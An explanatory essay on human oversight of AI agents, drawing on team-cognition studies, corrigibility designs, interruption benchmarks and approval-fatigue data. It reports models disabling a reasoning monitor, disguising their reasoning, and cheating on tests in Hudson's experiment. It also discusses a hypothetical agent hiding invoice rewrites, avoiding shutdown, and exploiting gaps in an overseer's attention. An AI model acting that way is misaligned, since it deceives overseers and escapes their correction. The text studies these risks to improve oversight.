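A developer will write a script to compare customers' totals only if she suspects the agent might change them. Her suspicion depends on what she knows about the agent and what it has told her, and the agent's knowledge of her may have little to do with either. Some researchers therefore give the agent's model of its overseer a smaller role. Some psychologists study how teammates in flight simulators exchange information. Other researchers study how well people understand the AI systems they work with. A few theorists are trying to design goals that would make an agent accept a correction without knowing why its overseer wants it.

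### Team cognition as an activity

Research on shared mental models treats a team's understanding as knowledge that its members hold. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), Cooke, Gorman, Myers and Duran argue that this understanding is an activity, that researchers should measure it for the team as a whole, and that it always depends on context. A team can have all the knowledge it needs and still fail because nobody passes it on in time. At minute 25, the billing agent knows it has rewritten some invoices, and the developer knows no customer's bill may change. Together they know enough to prevent the mistake, but the agent hasn't sent the message.

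This group of researchers studies three-person teams that fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. For each target, the navigator sends information about it, the pilot and the photographer negotiate a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a coordination score that uses only the times of these three events:

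κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Here I is when the information arrives, N is when the negotiation takes place, and F is when the photographer gives feedback. If these happen at 0, 60 and 90 seconds, κ is 90/30 = 3. If the navigator instead sends the information at 75 seconds, κ is 15/30 = 0.5. A score below 1 means that the information came after the negotiation in which it was needed, as it would if the billing agent mentioned the invoices only after the developer had agreed to the deletion.

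Researchers can calculate κ without asking anyone what they know, but a higher κ isn't necessarily better. In an experiment with 20 teams, those that used text chat had lower scores than those that spoke to each other, partly because recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. The text-chat teams did not perform significantly worse, although shorter delays were associated with better performance.

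### Training teams with disruptions

If a team's skill lies in how its members interact, practising different kinds of interaction should help more than learning about one another's jobs. In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen tested this with 26 teams that each flew nine simulated drone missions. Some teams cross-trained in one another's jobs, and some learned a standard procedure. The rest had perturbation training, in which the trainers restricted how members could interact so they had to coordinate in new ways. Three of the missions then tested how well the teams adapted to unfamiliar situations.

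Teams with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in one test and gained significantly more shared knowledge about teamwork. Teams that had learned the standard procedure adapted least well. So the training that most increased people's knowledge of their teammates was useful, but it wasn't the best preparation for surprises. The groups averaged fewer than nine teams each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

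A standard procedure might be harmful. In an earlier conference paper, *Knowledge training versus process training*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) found that perturbation training improved performance under high workload, while training in a rigid process made performance worse in one of the later missions. Supervising a coding agent usually follows a rigid routine too, in which the agent asks and the developer approves. A developer who has only practised approving may be slow to do anything else. She could run occasional drills in which the agent halts halfway through a job or submits a change with a planted fault, though these experiments did not test such drills.

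Familiarity may not help either. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) reports that teams without a long history of working together were more adaptive. An agent that has worked with one developer for a year may have an excellent model of her, but the two may also have settled into a single way of working. This is only an analogy, because the people in these teams could all change their habits, but an agent's habits depend partly on its training.

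### A software pilot on a human team

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), from the same group, then compared 30 three-member teams in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. In ten teams, the drone's pilot was a program. In another ten, it was a person who, like the other two members, had no experience of the task. In the last ten, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for sharing and requesting information at the right moments.

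The program's developers built it in ACT-R, a software framework that imitates human memory and attention, and gave it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It was not a language model and had trouble with ordinary chat, so the participants wrote to it from a template. The table shows the averages from the project's final report.

| Measure | Software pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Experimenter with a script |
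|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (starts at 1,000, minus penalties) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Updates about one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The software flew worse than the inexperienced people, but its teams' scores did not differ significantly from those of their teams. The scores slightly overstate the software's performance, because in four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates and the researchers replaced those missions' team scores with statistical estimates. Using estimates is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but someone deciding whether to supervise such a system would most want to know about those four missions.

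Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the software relied more on asking for information than on volunteering it. Their counts support only part of this. These teams did volunteer less and repeat their requests more often, but they never asked about one another's status more than the all-human teams did. They asked about 5.5 times in the first mission and 5.8 times in the last, while the all-human teams went from 14.2 times to 7.4. The teams with the software also showed no sign of learning to anticipate each other.

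The experimenter's teams did best, which supports the interactive view, because the script told the pilot when to speak and didn't require any guesses about what a particular teammate was thinking. But whoever wrote the script knew what a photographer needs and when, so the script contained a model of the teammates' jobs. The same is true of a rule that makes the billing agent report every departure from the approved plan. Its designers need to understand reviewers in general, but the only thing the agent needs to know about its own reviewer is what she approved.

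The experimenters were also better pilots, which accounts for an unknown part of their teams' lead. The task was to take photographs quickly, and nobody planted a fault in the software or tried to stop it. The study is therefore some evidence about how overseers come to notice problems, but very little about whether an agent accepts correction.

### What the overseer knows about the agent

In another experiment in the same project, a person flew the drone from a separate room in all 20 teams, but the researchers told half of the teams that the pilot was software. Both groups performed equally well. Those told that the pilot was software liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission. They also gave more suggestions (696 against 511), mainly in two of the five missions. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a greater need for control. When asked afterwards,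 90% of the people told that the pilot was software said they had at some point suspected it was human, though the question may have suggested the idea. People's beliefs about a teammate seem to affect how they supervise it, even when they doubt those beliefs.

An accurate belief about an agent's weaknesses is more useful. Suppose a coding agent changes 100 records and gets five of them wrong, and the developer has time to check 20. If she picks them at random, she will find one mistake on average. If she knows that this agent tends to go wrong on old invoices, and four of the five mistakes are among the 20 old invoices, she can find four. The agent is equally accurate in both cases and knows nothing about her in either. (The numbers are invented.)

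Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, cite Bansal and colleagues (2019), among others, for the view that people need an accurate mental model of what an AI system knows and can do to work well with it. They tested a related idea using data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama improved it by 16.

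Riedl and Weidmann also estimated each person's ability to work alone and with AI. The two abilities were only moderately correlated (0.34), so the best solo performers were not always the best collaborators. They then had language models rate each person's prompts for signs of theory of mind, such as allowing for what the AI did and didn't know. People with higher ratings did better with the AI. They showed no clear advantage when working alone, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. When someone's prompts for a question showed more theory of mind than usual for that person, the AI's answers tended to be better.

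This is modest support for the idea that the overseer's model of the agent matters. The rank correlation between theory of mind and the part of collaborative ability unrelated to solo ability was 0.22. The theory of mind ratings come from the prompts themselves, and a clear prompt may get a good answer whether or not its author was thinking about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann checked that effort, readability and spelling did not explain the result, but they accept that their data cannot show cause and effect. Answering an exam question with an AI also differs from finding out what it has done to a database.

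Their second dataset more closely resembles oversight. It covers 1,621 people, some of whom received a fixed recommendation and explanation from an AI but could not ask it questions. Those who received recommendations did better on average than people without AI because they often followed correct advice. But they did worse than people without AI on every question the AI got wrong. In the conversational data, by contrast, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone.

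A deletion request with a tidy justification resembles the fixed recommendation. If conversation explains the difference between the two datasets, a developer should question the agent about its work before approving the request. But the datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so conversation may not be the cause. Conversation didn't always help, either. The statistical model estimates that people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama.

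Riedl and Weidmann think the AI should do some of the adapting. They found no sign of unusual interactions between particular people and particular questions. One explanation they suggest is that people adapt to the AI while the AI does not adapt to them. They propose training AI systems to respond to what users are thinking, which would require the kind of model of the person that this view is meant to do without.

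### Accepting correction without reading the overseer's mind

A well-informed developer still needs an agent that stops when she tells it to. In the off-switch game, the agent stops because it takes her command as evidence about what she wants. Several other designs are meant to produce the same behaviour in an agent that doesn't interpret her command this way.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, reviews the main ones. In safe interruptibility, which Orseau and Armstrong proposed in 2016, the agent follows its original goal until it receives a shutdown signal, then shuts down. Hudson notes that this works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out the agent itself and the signal. Utility indifference adds a term to the agent's goal that cancels out any gain or loss it expects from a correction. In the shutdown example from the first section, finishing the task was worth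 10 and being stopped was worth 2. Adding 8 to the value of being stopped would make them equal, so the agent would gain nothing from a vague report. Holtman's 2020 version has a similar restriction, according to Hudson.

Hudson's own method is meant to work for almost any goal, even if the agent knows that it exists and that people may change it. His example is a small grid on which an agent has to reach a target. On the way it must cross a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to press a button that disables these requests. People want it to go straight to the target and shut down if asked. Punishing it for ignoring requests makes the detour attractive, and rewarding it for shutting down makes it hang around on the tile until a request comes. The transformation has four steps:

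1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Each action now comes in two versions, one that accepts any correction that arrives and one that ignores it. With a free refusal available, there is no reason to pay for the detour.
2. Make the agent care only about its next reward, and give it that reward as soon as it chooses an action. The reward is the action's predicted long-term value under the original goal. The agent then has no later rewards to protect by staying switched on.
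3. Calculate this value as if the agent were going to refuse corrections, even if it has chosen to accept them.
4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

The resulting reward for an action is

value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses corrections + b × (1 if it accepts them, 0 if it refuses)

where b is the bonus. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, the tile sends a request half the time, and b is 0.1. (These numbers are also invented.)

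| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Both goals favour going straight to the target, but the original goal favours refusing to shut down, while the transformed goal favours accepting. The chance of a shutdown request affects only the middle column, so an agent with the transformed goal doesn't need to predict whether its overseer will stop it or understand why she would. The calculation that made a vague report worthwhile in the first section no longer applies, because the agent gains nothing from a lower chance of being stopped.

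Hudson proves that the transformed goal makes the agent accept corrections and costs nothing in performance as long as nobody requests one. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The original goal must not value its own survival. An agent that wants to keep its present goals for their own sake is outside the theorem.
- An action must have the same effects in the world whatever goal the agent has when it takes it.
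- Corrections must come through channels that the designers have chosen in advance.
- Blocking those channels must cost the agent at least a little. If it costs nothing, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

In practice, the agent must also predict the value of its actions fairly well, including what would happen if it refused a correction. An extension covers helper agents, but designers must identify which actions would create one that resists correction.

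The requirement that blocking must leave the agent worse off is a problem for the billing agent's reports. Under the transformed goal, the agent has no motive to hide the rewritten invoices or to mention them, and leaving them out makes the report shorter. Hudson acknowledges that the motive to keep people informed has to come from the original goal. Nayebi's scheme in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds that motive in. It ranks the agent's objectives lexicographically, meaning that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one, and it places deference and truthfulness above the task. An agent would still have to work out which true statements the developer needs to hear.

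Hudson also tried the transformation on language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. Three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, had to write code that passed tests, which was possible only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intent to cheat. When Hudson instructed the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

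This is a large effect for a change of instructions, but the experiment did not test a plain request to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well. The transformation made the models easier to stop, which was Hudson's only aim, but it did not improve what they did, and they still cheated in about 92% of cases. Someone still had to notice the cheating. The monitor caught nearly all of it, but a developer who skims her agent's reports would catch much less.

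### When the user changes the request

A shutdown request needs no interpretation, but most corrections do. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduce InterruptBench, a test of how well agents handle changes to a request while they are working on it. It uses 165 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, including an online shop, a forum and a map. An AI model rewrote each task as an incomplete or incorrect initial request and a later message that put it right, and the researchers checked the results by hand. There are three kinds of change:

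- In an addition, the user supplies a missing detail.
- In a revision, the user corrects a mistake.
- In a retraction, the user drops a requirement.

The agent first works on the initial request from start to finish. The researchers then replay its actions, insert the new message 60% of the way through, and let it continue from there. It succeeds if it achieves what the user finally asked for. They tested six models from 2025, including Qwen3, whose exact version the paper gives inconsistently. The table shows success rates calculated from the paper's counts of successes and failures. The figures in brackets are for agents that never received the message. (Two of the paper's captions swap the labels on these counts. The rates here use the reading that matches its graphs.)

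| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Every model used the new information to some extent. This was clearest after revisions, where agents that never received the message almost always failed. But even the best model failed nearly half the time. Success rates rose for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off, so an agent that hasn't adapted by then probably won't.

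We can't attribute all these failures to the interruption, because Zou and colleagues do not report how often each model succeeds when the user gives the full, correct request at the start. Some of the tasks may simply have been too hard. Newer models probably do better. The paper also reports that weaker models handle late changes less well, but its table gives identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four positions tested, which looks like a copying error. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better when the change came late.

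Some models had more trouble with several corrections in a row. In a separate test where the initial request needed three changes, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 21% of the time after one change, 36% after two and 42% after all three. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 12% to 21% after the second change but stayed at 21% after the third, possibly because the third message interfered with the first two.

An agent can accept a correction without carrying it out. In one example, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university in Pittsburgh. After the agent enters a starting point and requests the route, the user adds that the trip should start from a museum called Randyland. In the failed attempt, the agent doesn't change the starting point on the map, so it reports times for the old route. In the successful one, it changes the starting point, recalculates the route and then answers. Because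 the user had stated the new wish clearly, a better model of the user would not have helped the agent, which lacked an accurate record of its own earlier work.

In the billing case, the agent would need to know more about the developer. If she types "leave the invoices alone" at minute 30, the instruction also covers the invoices the agent has already rewritten, but she doesn't know there are any. The agent could obey her words alone by making no further changes, but if it also represented what she believes, it could work out that she wants the old invoices back. This is a good argument for an overseer model, because none of the schemes for accepting correction specifies what a correction means.

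The agent could also manage with a rule that, after any correction, it lists everything it has already done to the same records and asks whether to undo it. The developer would then learn about the rewrite and could decide for herself. But she would also get a question after every correction, even when the answer is obvious, and the agent would have to wait for her reply while she is in her meeting.

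## Does predicting the overseer's attention improve supervision or reduce it?

A developer who gets a question after every correction will soon start answering without reading, because she also has a meeting and her colleagues' code to attend to. Her approvals then mean very little, but she can't approve or reject anything if the agent never asks. An agent that can predict when she is free and what she is likely to object to might ask less often and get better answers, but it might also work out which of its actions she won't look at.

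### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule covers the main considerations. The agent should ask before an action if

p × L × q > c

where p is the chance that the action is a mistake, L is the loss if the mistake goes ahead, q is the chance that the overseer catches it when asked, and c is what the question costs her in time and concentration. The left side is the average loss that the question prevents.

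Suppose the billing agent takes 60 actions in its hour. The table measures losses in minutes of repair work. It assumes that an attentive reviewer catches half the mistakes she is asked about and that each question costs her two minutes. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Action | Number of actions | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Loss that one question prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
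| Reading files and running tests | 40 | 1% | 5 | 0.025 |
| Editing the migration script | 18 | 5% | 30 | 0.75 |
| Rewriting the old invoices | 1 | 20% | 600 | 60 |
| Deleting the old table | 1 | 5% | 2,400 | 60 |

Only the last two questions are worth more than the two minutes each takes to answer. Asking just those two takes four minutes of her time and prevents 120 minutes of repairs on average. If the agent asked about all 60 actions and she spent two minutes on each, the review would take twice as long as the job itself, so she would speed up. If clicking through so many requests cut her chance of catching a mistake to 5%, all 60 questions together would prevent only about 13 minutes of repairs.

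The first two factors, p and L, concern the task, and the other two concern the overseer. In this example the agent needs to know almost nothing about her to choose its questions, because any q above about 2% leads to the same two questions. Her attention matters more for when to ask them. At minute 40 she is in her meeting and might have only a 1% chance of noticing anything wrong with the deletion. Asking would then save 1.2 minutes of repairs on average but take two minutes, so under the rule the agent should delete the table without asking. The same problem arises in the off-switch game, where an agent has less reason to consult an overseer it considers unreliable.

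The rule fails here because it compares asking now only with going ahead. The agent could also wait five minutes, until she is paying attention again and the question is worth 60. A low estimate of her attention is therefore a reason to postpone a risky action or check it another way, rather than skip the question.

The rule also works only if the agent recognises the risk. If it regards the invoice rewrite as routine formatting with a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, asking seems to save only 0.3 minutes of repairs on average, so the agent won't ask. Knowing the developer's calendar doesn't correct that estimate. Requiring approval for every change to production records would help, though it would also lead to some needless questions.

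### What too many requests do to a reviewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval fatigue with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

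The decline fits the idea that repeated requests tire reviewers. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so asking less often would not be enough. The testers also had little at stake, and people protecting their own company's database may be more careful.

Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. In the published counts, the testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

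Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. The test also suited an automated check because the commands were obviously dangerous, whereas rewriting old invoices looks harmless unless one knows what the developer wants. An automated check can still save her a great deal of attention without predicting anything about it. The software company Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to an interruption.

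In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan can be a normal way of refining it. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with questions about what they want than with questions about a single command. A developer can judge "Should old invoices keep their original format?" more easily than a line of database code, so the wording of a request may matter as much as its timing.

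An agent that asks too often can also end up with no human approval, because people can skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Predicting when people step in

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce requests by predicting when people would intervene. Their 20 participants chose half of the 400 web tasks themselves. An agent running on GPT-4o proposed each action, and the participant could let it continue, pause it or take over. People stepped in to correct errors, clarify their preferences, and handle things that were difficult for the agent, such as drop-down menus.

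Guo and colleagues then measured how often each person stepped in, how much of the work they did, how late they did it, and how often they handed control back. They used these measures to sort the participants into four groups:

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and usually finished the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, did a lot of the work and sometimes handed control back.
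- Hands-off users hardly ever stepped in.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, usually earlier, and then let the agent continue.

The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, so the groups are a convenient way to describe 20 people and may not be natural types of overseer.

The researchers next trained two open models to predict whether a person would step in at each action. Accuracy rose by 61.4 percentage points for Gemma 27B, from 23.9% to 85.3%, and by 63.4 points for the smaller LLaVA 8B, from 18.3% to 81.7%. But people stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" would also score 85.3%.

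| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of interventions it predicted | Share of its alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no intervention" | 85.3% | 0% | None raised |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained for this task | 68.1% | 32.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and asked to reason | 64.1% | 56.8% | 22.1% |

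Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. Afterwards it raised few false alarms but missed 29 of the 37 interventions. On a timing measure that rewards an alarm at the right step and penalises earlier false ones, it scored 0.303 out of 1, compared with 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0 for always answering "no intervention". A predictor like this could spare people many needless questions, but it would be a poor safeguard if a missed intervention meant a deleted table.

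Training the model further for each group generally improved its predictions for that group, except for the takeover group, which provided only 11 intervention steps for training. Guo and colleagues left the hands-off users out of the prediction data because those users provided no interventions to predict. That was reasonable for this test, but these users may most need an agent that stops without prompting, and a model fitted to their behaviour would learn never to stop and ask them.

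Finally, the researchers put the predictor into a working agent, which asked for input only when it predicted that the user would step in. Users rated this agent 36.8% higher than the earlier one on average across six questions, which covered topics such as effort, control and speed. All 20 original participants were invited back, but only four took part, so the researchers recruited 12 new people. The result therefore compares these 16 people's ratings with earlier ratings from a mostly different group, without random assignment.

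The agents were otherwise the same, and Guo and colleagues credit the whole improvement to the predictor, but differences between the two groups of users could also have contributed. Participants agreed fairly strongly (5.75 out of 7) that the new agent avoided unnecessary interruptions, and they liked not having to watch it continuously. However, the study measured how useful people found the agent, not how many of its mistakes they caught. If people watch less because they expect the agent to ask, the mistakes it doesn't ask about become more dangerous.

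### When people step in and when they should

An agent that can predict when a developer will step in does not necessarily know when she should. Suppose the agent makes ten mistakes in 100 steps. The developer notices four of them and stops the agent, and she stops it three more times because it is slow. A perfect predictor of her behaviour would flag those seven steps but miss the other six mistakes, so an agent that relied on it would not ask her about those six.

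People interrupt coding agents for varied reasons. In a February 2026 analysis, Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% when the user had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% when the user wanted to take the next step personally. A model trained on all these interruptions would learn to predict users' impatience as well as their judgement.

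Predicting the agent's failures instead of the overseer's behaviour avoids that problem but creates another. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, point out that two situations can carry the same risk of failure and still call for different responses. If the migration is about to fail while a backup exists, the developer can rescue it. If the only copy of the data has gone, interrupting her won't bring it back. The value of an intervention is therefore a difference:

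value of intervening = expected result if someone steps in − expected result if the agent continues

Ordinary logs record only what happened, so they cannot show how a different choice would have turned out. Zhang and colleagues therefore used simulated tasks that they could replay. They returned an agent to the same point and tried letting it continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, handing over was the best choice at 46% of the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%.

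They then trained the controller to predict how good the result would be if the expert took over, instead of whether the agent would fail. With everything else the same, the average shortfall from the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, a controller that learned from the results of interventions handed over fewer tasks and succeeded on more than one triggered by predicted failure. It handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%, while the other handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%.

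The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. The help in the live test came from a stronger AI model, GPT-5.4, which is always available and doesn't get tired. With a human overseer, the value of a question also depends on what she knows and how closely she reads it. For human oversight, a company could have a fresh reviewer with full information go through past jobs, including the parts nobody interrupted. The reviewer's judgements would make better training labels than a record of when a busy developer typed "stop".

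In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used clean labels to reduce needless questions from AI agents. Their agent has to either act on a short request or ask a question about it. An agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam might ask which draft the user means even when there is only one. Four of the five families of small models they studied asked needless questions on more than 80% of clear requests. Using the labels, the researchers found a feature of each model's internal activity that they could adjust to turn 72–100% of the needless questions into correct actions. Changing the models' written instructions made the problem worse.

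The labels came from a program that checked every case and had access to the right answer. Human annotators agreed with its labels, but a developer with other work to do could not have produced such a complete record. If her interruptions replaced the program's labels, the data would again reflect the gaps in her attention.

The study's measure of an overseer's burden shows how those gaps could reward the wrong behaviour:

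burden = (cases watched + 2 × interventions) / all cases

Suppose an overseer watches 20 of 100 jobs and intervenes five times. The burden on her is 0.30. If the agent makes the same five mistakes in jobs she isn't watching, the burden falls to 0.20, although its work is no better. Zavattari and colleagues therefore also report how many failures there would be if someone watched every job. A company that trained agents only to reduce interventions would reward them for making mistakes when nobody was watching.

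### How developers spend their attention

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers to describe four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks. Several put considerable effort into the plan, hoping to have less to review and repair later.

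Many of the 17 people interviewed took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Many skimmed for anything odd, and some trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. Others were stricter, and one reported reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are. But a predictor trained on people who use these shortcuts would predict few objections to unfamiliar code, where reviewers are least able to spot mistakes.

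Relying on the plan is risky because agents don't always follow it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 6,623 failures in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. In 763 of them, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, for example by ignoring a plan the user had approved. In 276, it took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have continued.

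These Reddit counts don't show that agents ask too few questions more often than too many. People choose what to post, and in a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the counts had almost no relationship with how many people had experienced each failure. Participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5, and missing questions among those that were both serious and hard to notice, though only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Because users see every needless question immediately but may never discover the question an agent should have asked, training on feedback given during use could teach agents to ask too little.

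Anthropic's logs are somewhat reassuring. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a request (13%) or get approval (11%). An agent can recognise many of these moments from its own uncertainty about the task, without estimating how busy anyone is. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may still be stopping at the wrong moments.

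The agent's own questions are especially important on complex work because people check less of it. In Anthropic's wider data on agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, since the classifier sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

Asking a question is also different from leaving the decision to the person. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 chat models on both. In one set of 500 messages, simulated users asked the model to make an important life decision for them and said they would act on its answer. The models averaged 39.2% of the available points for handing the decision back. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The models typically expressed some hesitation and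 then recommended a choice.

The models averaged only 24.2% on asking for missing information, but scores were rising quickly. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while the four highest-scoring newer models, including xAI's Grok 4, scored between 62% and 81%. So a model can ask good questions without leaving important decisions to people. Sturgeon and colleagues tested single messages and used an AI model to score the replies, and they warn against treating the benchmark as a target. The results don't show whether an agent would stop before deleting a table, but they do suggest a risk for a tired overseer, who can easily accept a recommendation without considering the alternatives.

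### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Approval fatigue can pass after a break, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry about a more lasting decline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. A developer who rarely writes code gets less practice at finding faults in it and knows less about the system she is responsible for, so she may be poorly prepared to take over when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

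Training could make the decline worse. If a company treats a tired overseer's quick approvals as evidence of good work, it may train agents to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has less reason to think carefully, and the approvals become even weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect could choose its timing or explanations to hide a problem, which is the clearest danger in predicting an overseer's attention.

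The case for lasting damage is less certain than the evidence of fatigue within a session. It rests partly on people's own accounts and on evidence from other kinds of work, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. A plausible example comes from the interviews with developers, where one participant had trouble making a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code. But in the logs described earlier, experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than new ones. That doesn't fit a simple picture of people becoming passive, although more interruptions need not mean better supervision.

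Against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that authorising actions in the middle of a long plan is different from judging the documents a search engine returns. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation and can be misled by a wrong one.

The same facts can also be used to argue for timing requests around a person's workload. If attention is scarce, the agent should save it for decisions that need it, for example by holding the deletion request until after the meeting. Human teams also change how they communicate when workload rises. Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose follow this logic: setting limits in advance on what an agent may do, grouping related changes for review, automating checks that need no human judgement, and giving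 overseers breaks. They even suggest that an agent could assess its user's behaviour to avoid overloading them.

So the two sides need not disagree about whether anyone should estimate the overseer's attention, because the effect on supervision depends on how the estimate is used. Using it to delay a request or send it to a second reviewer makes a proper check of the agent's work more likely. But if it is used to waive approval for a risky action, the check is lost when the overseer is least able to notice. The separate scheduling program suggested earlier could hold the estimate and keep it from the agent.

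Such a program would need data on whether she is catching mistakes, which her past approvals don't provide. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's work and recording whether the overseer finds them. This is a more direct measure of q in the rule for asking than a guess based on her calendar. If she misses several, her employer can give her a break or bring in someone else. The researchers acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge her performance.

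Planted errors would also serve as the practice drills suggested earlier, because an agent that asks only two questions an hour and is usually right gives her few chances to refuse anything. But each planted error takes some attention that the better timing was meant to save, so an employer would have to use them sparingly.

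## Does knowing what the overseer believes make an agent clearer or more misleading?

Good timing gets the developer's attention, but what she learns in those two minutes depends on what the agent tells her. The agent has to know that she hasn't heard about the rewritten invoices, whether it wants to explain them properly or hide them. Robotics researchers encountered this early, and in their version a single formula covers both explaining and hiding.

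### Motion that reveals a goal and motion that hides it

Two cups stand side by side on a table. A robot arm reaches for the left one while a person tries to guess which cup it is heading for. In 2013 Dragan and colleagues called motion legible if it lets an observer predict the goal quickly and confidently, as *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) summarises their definition. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the measure:

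legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

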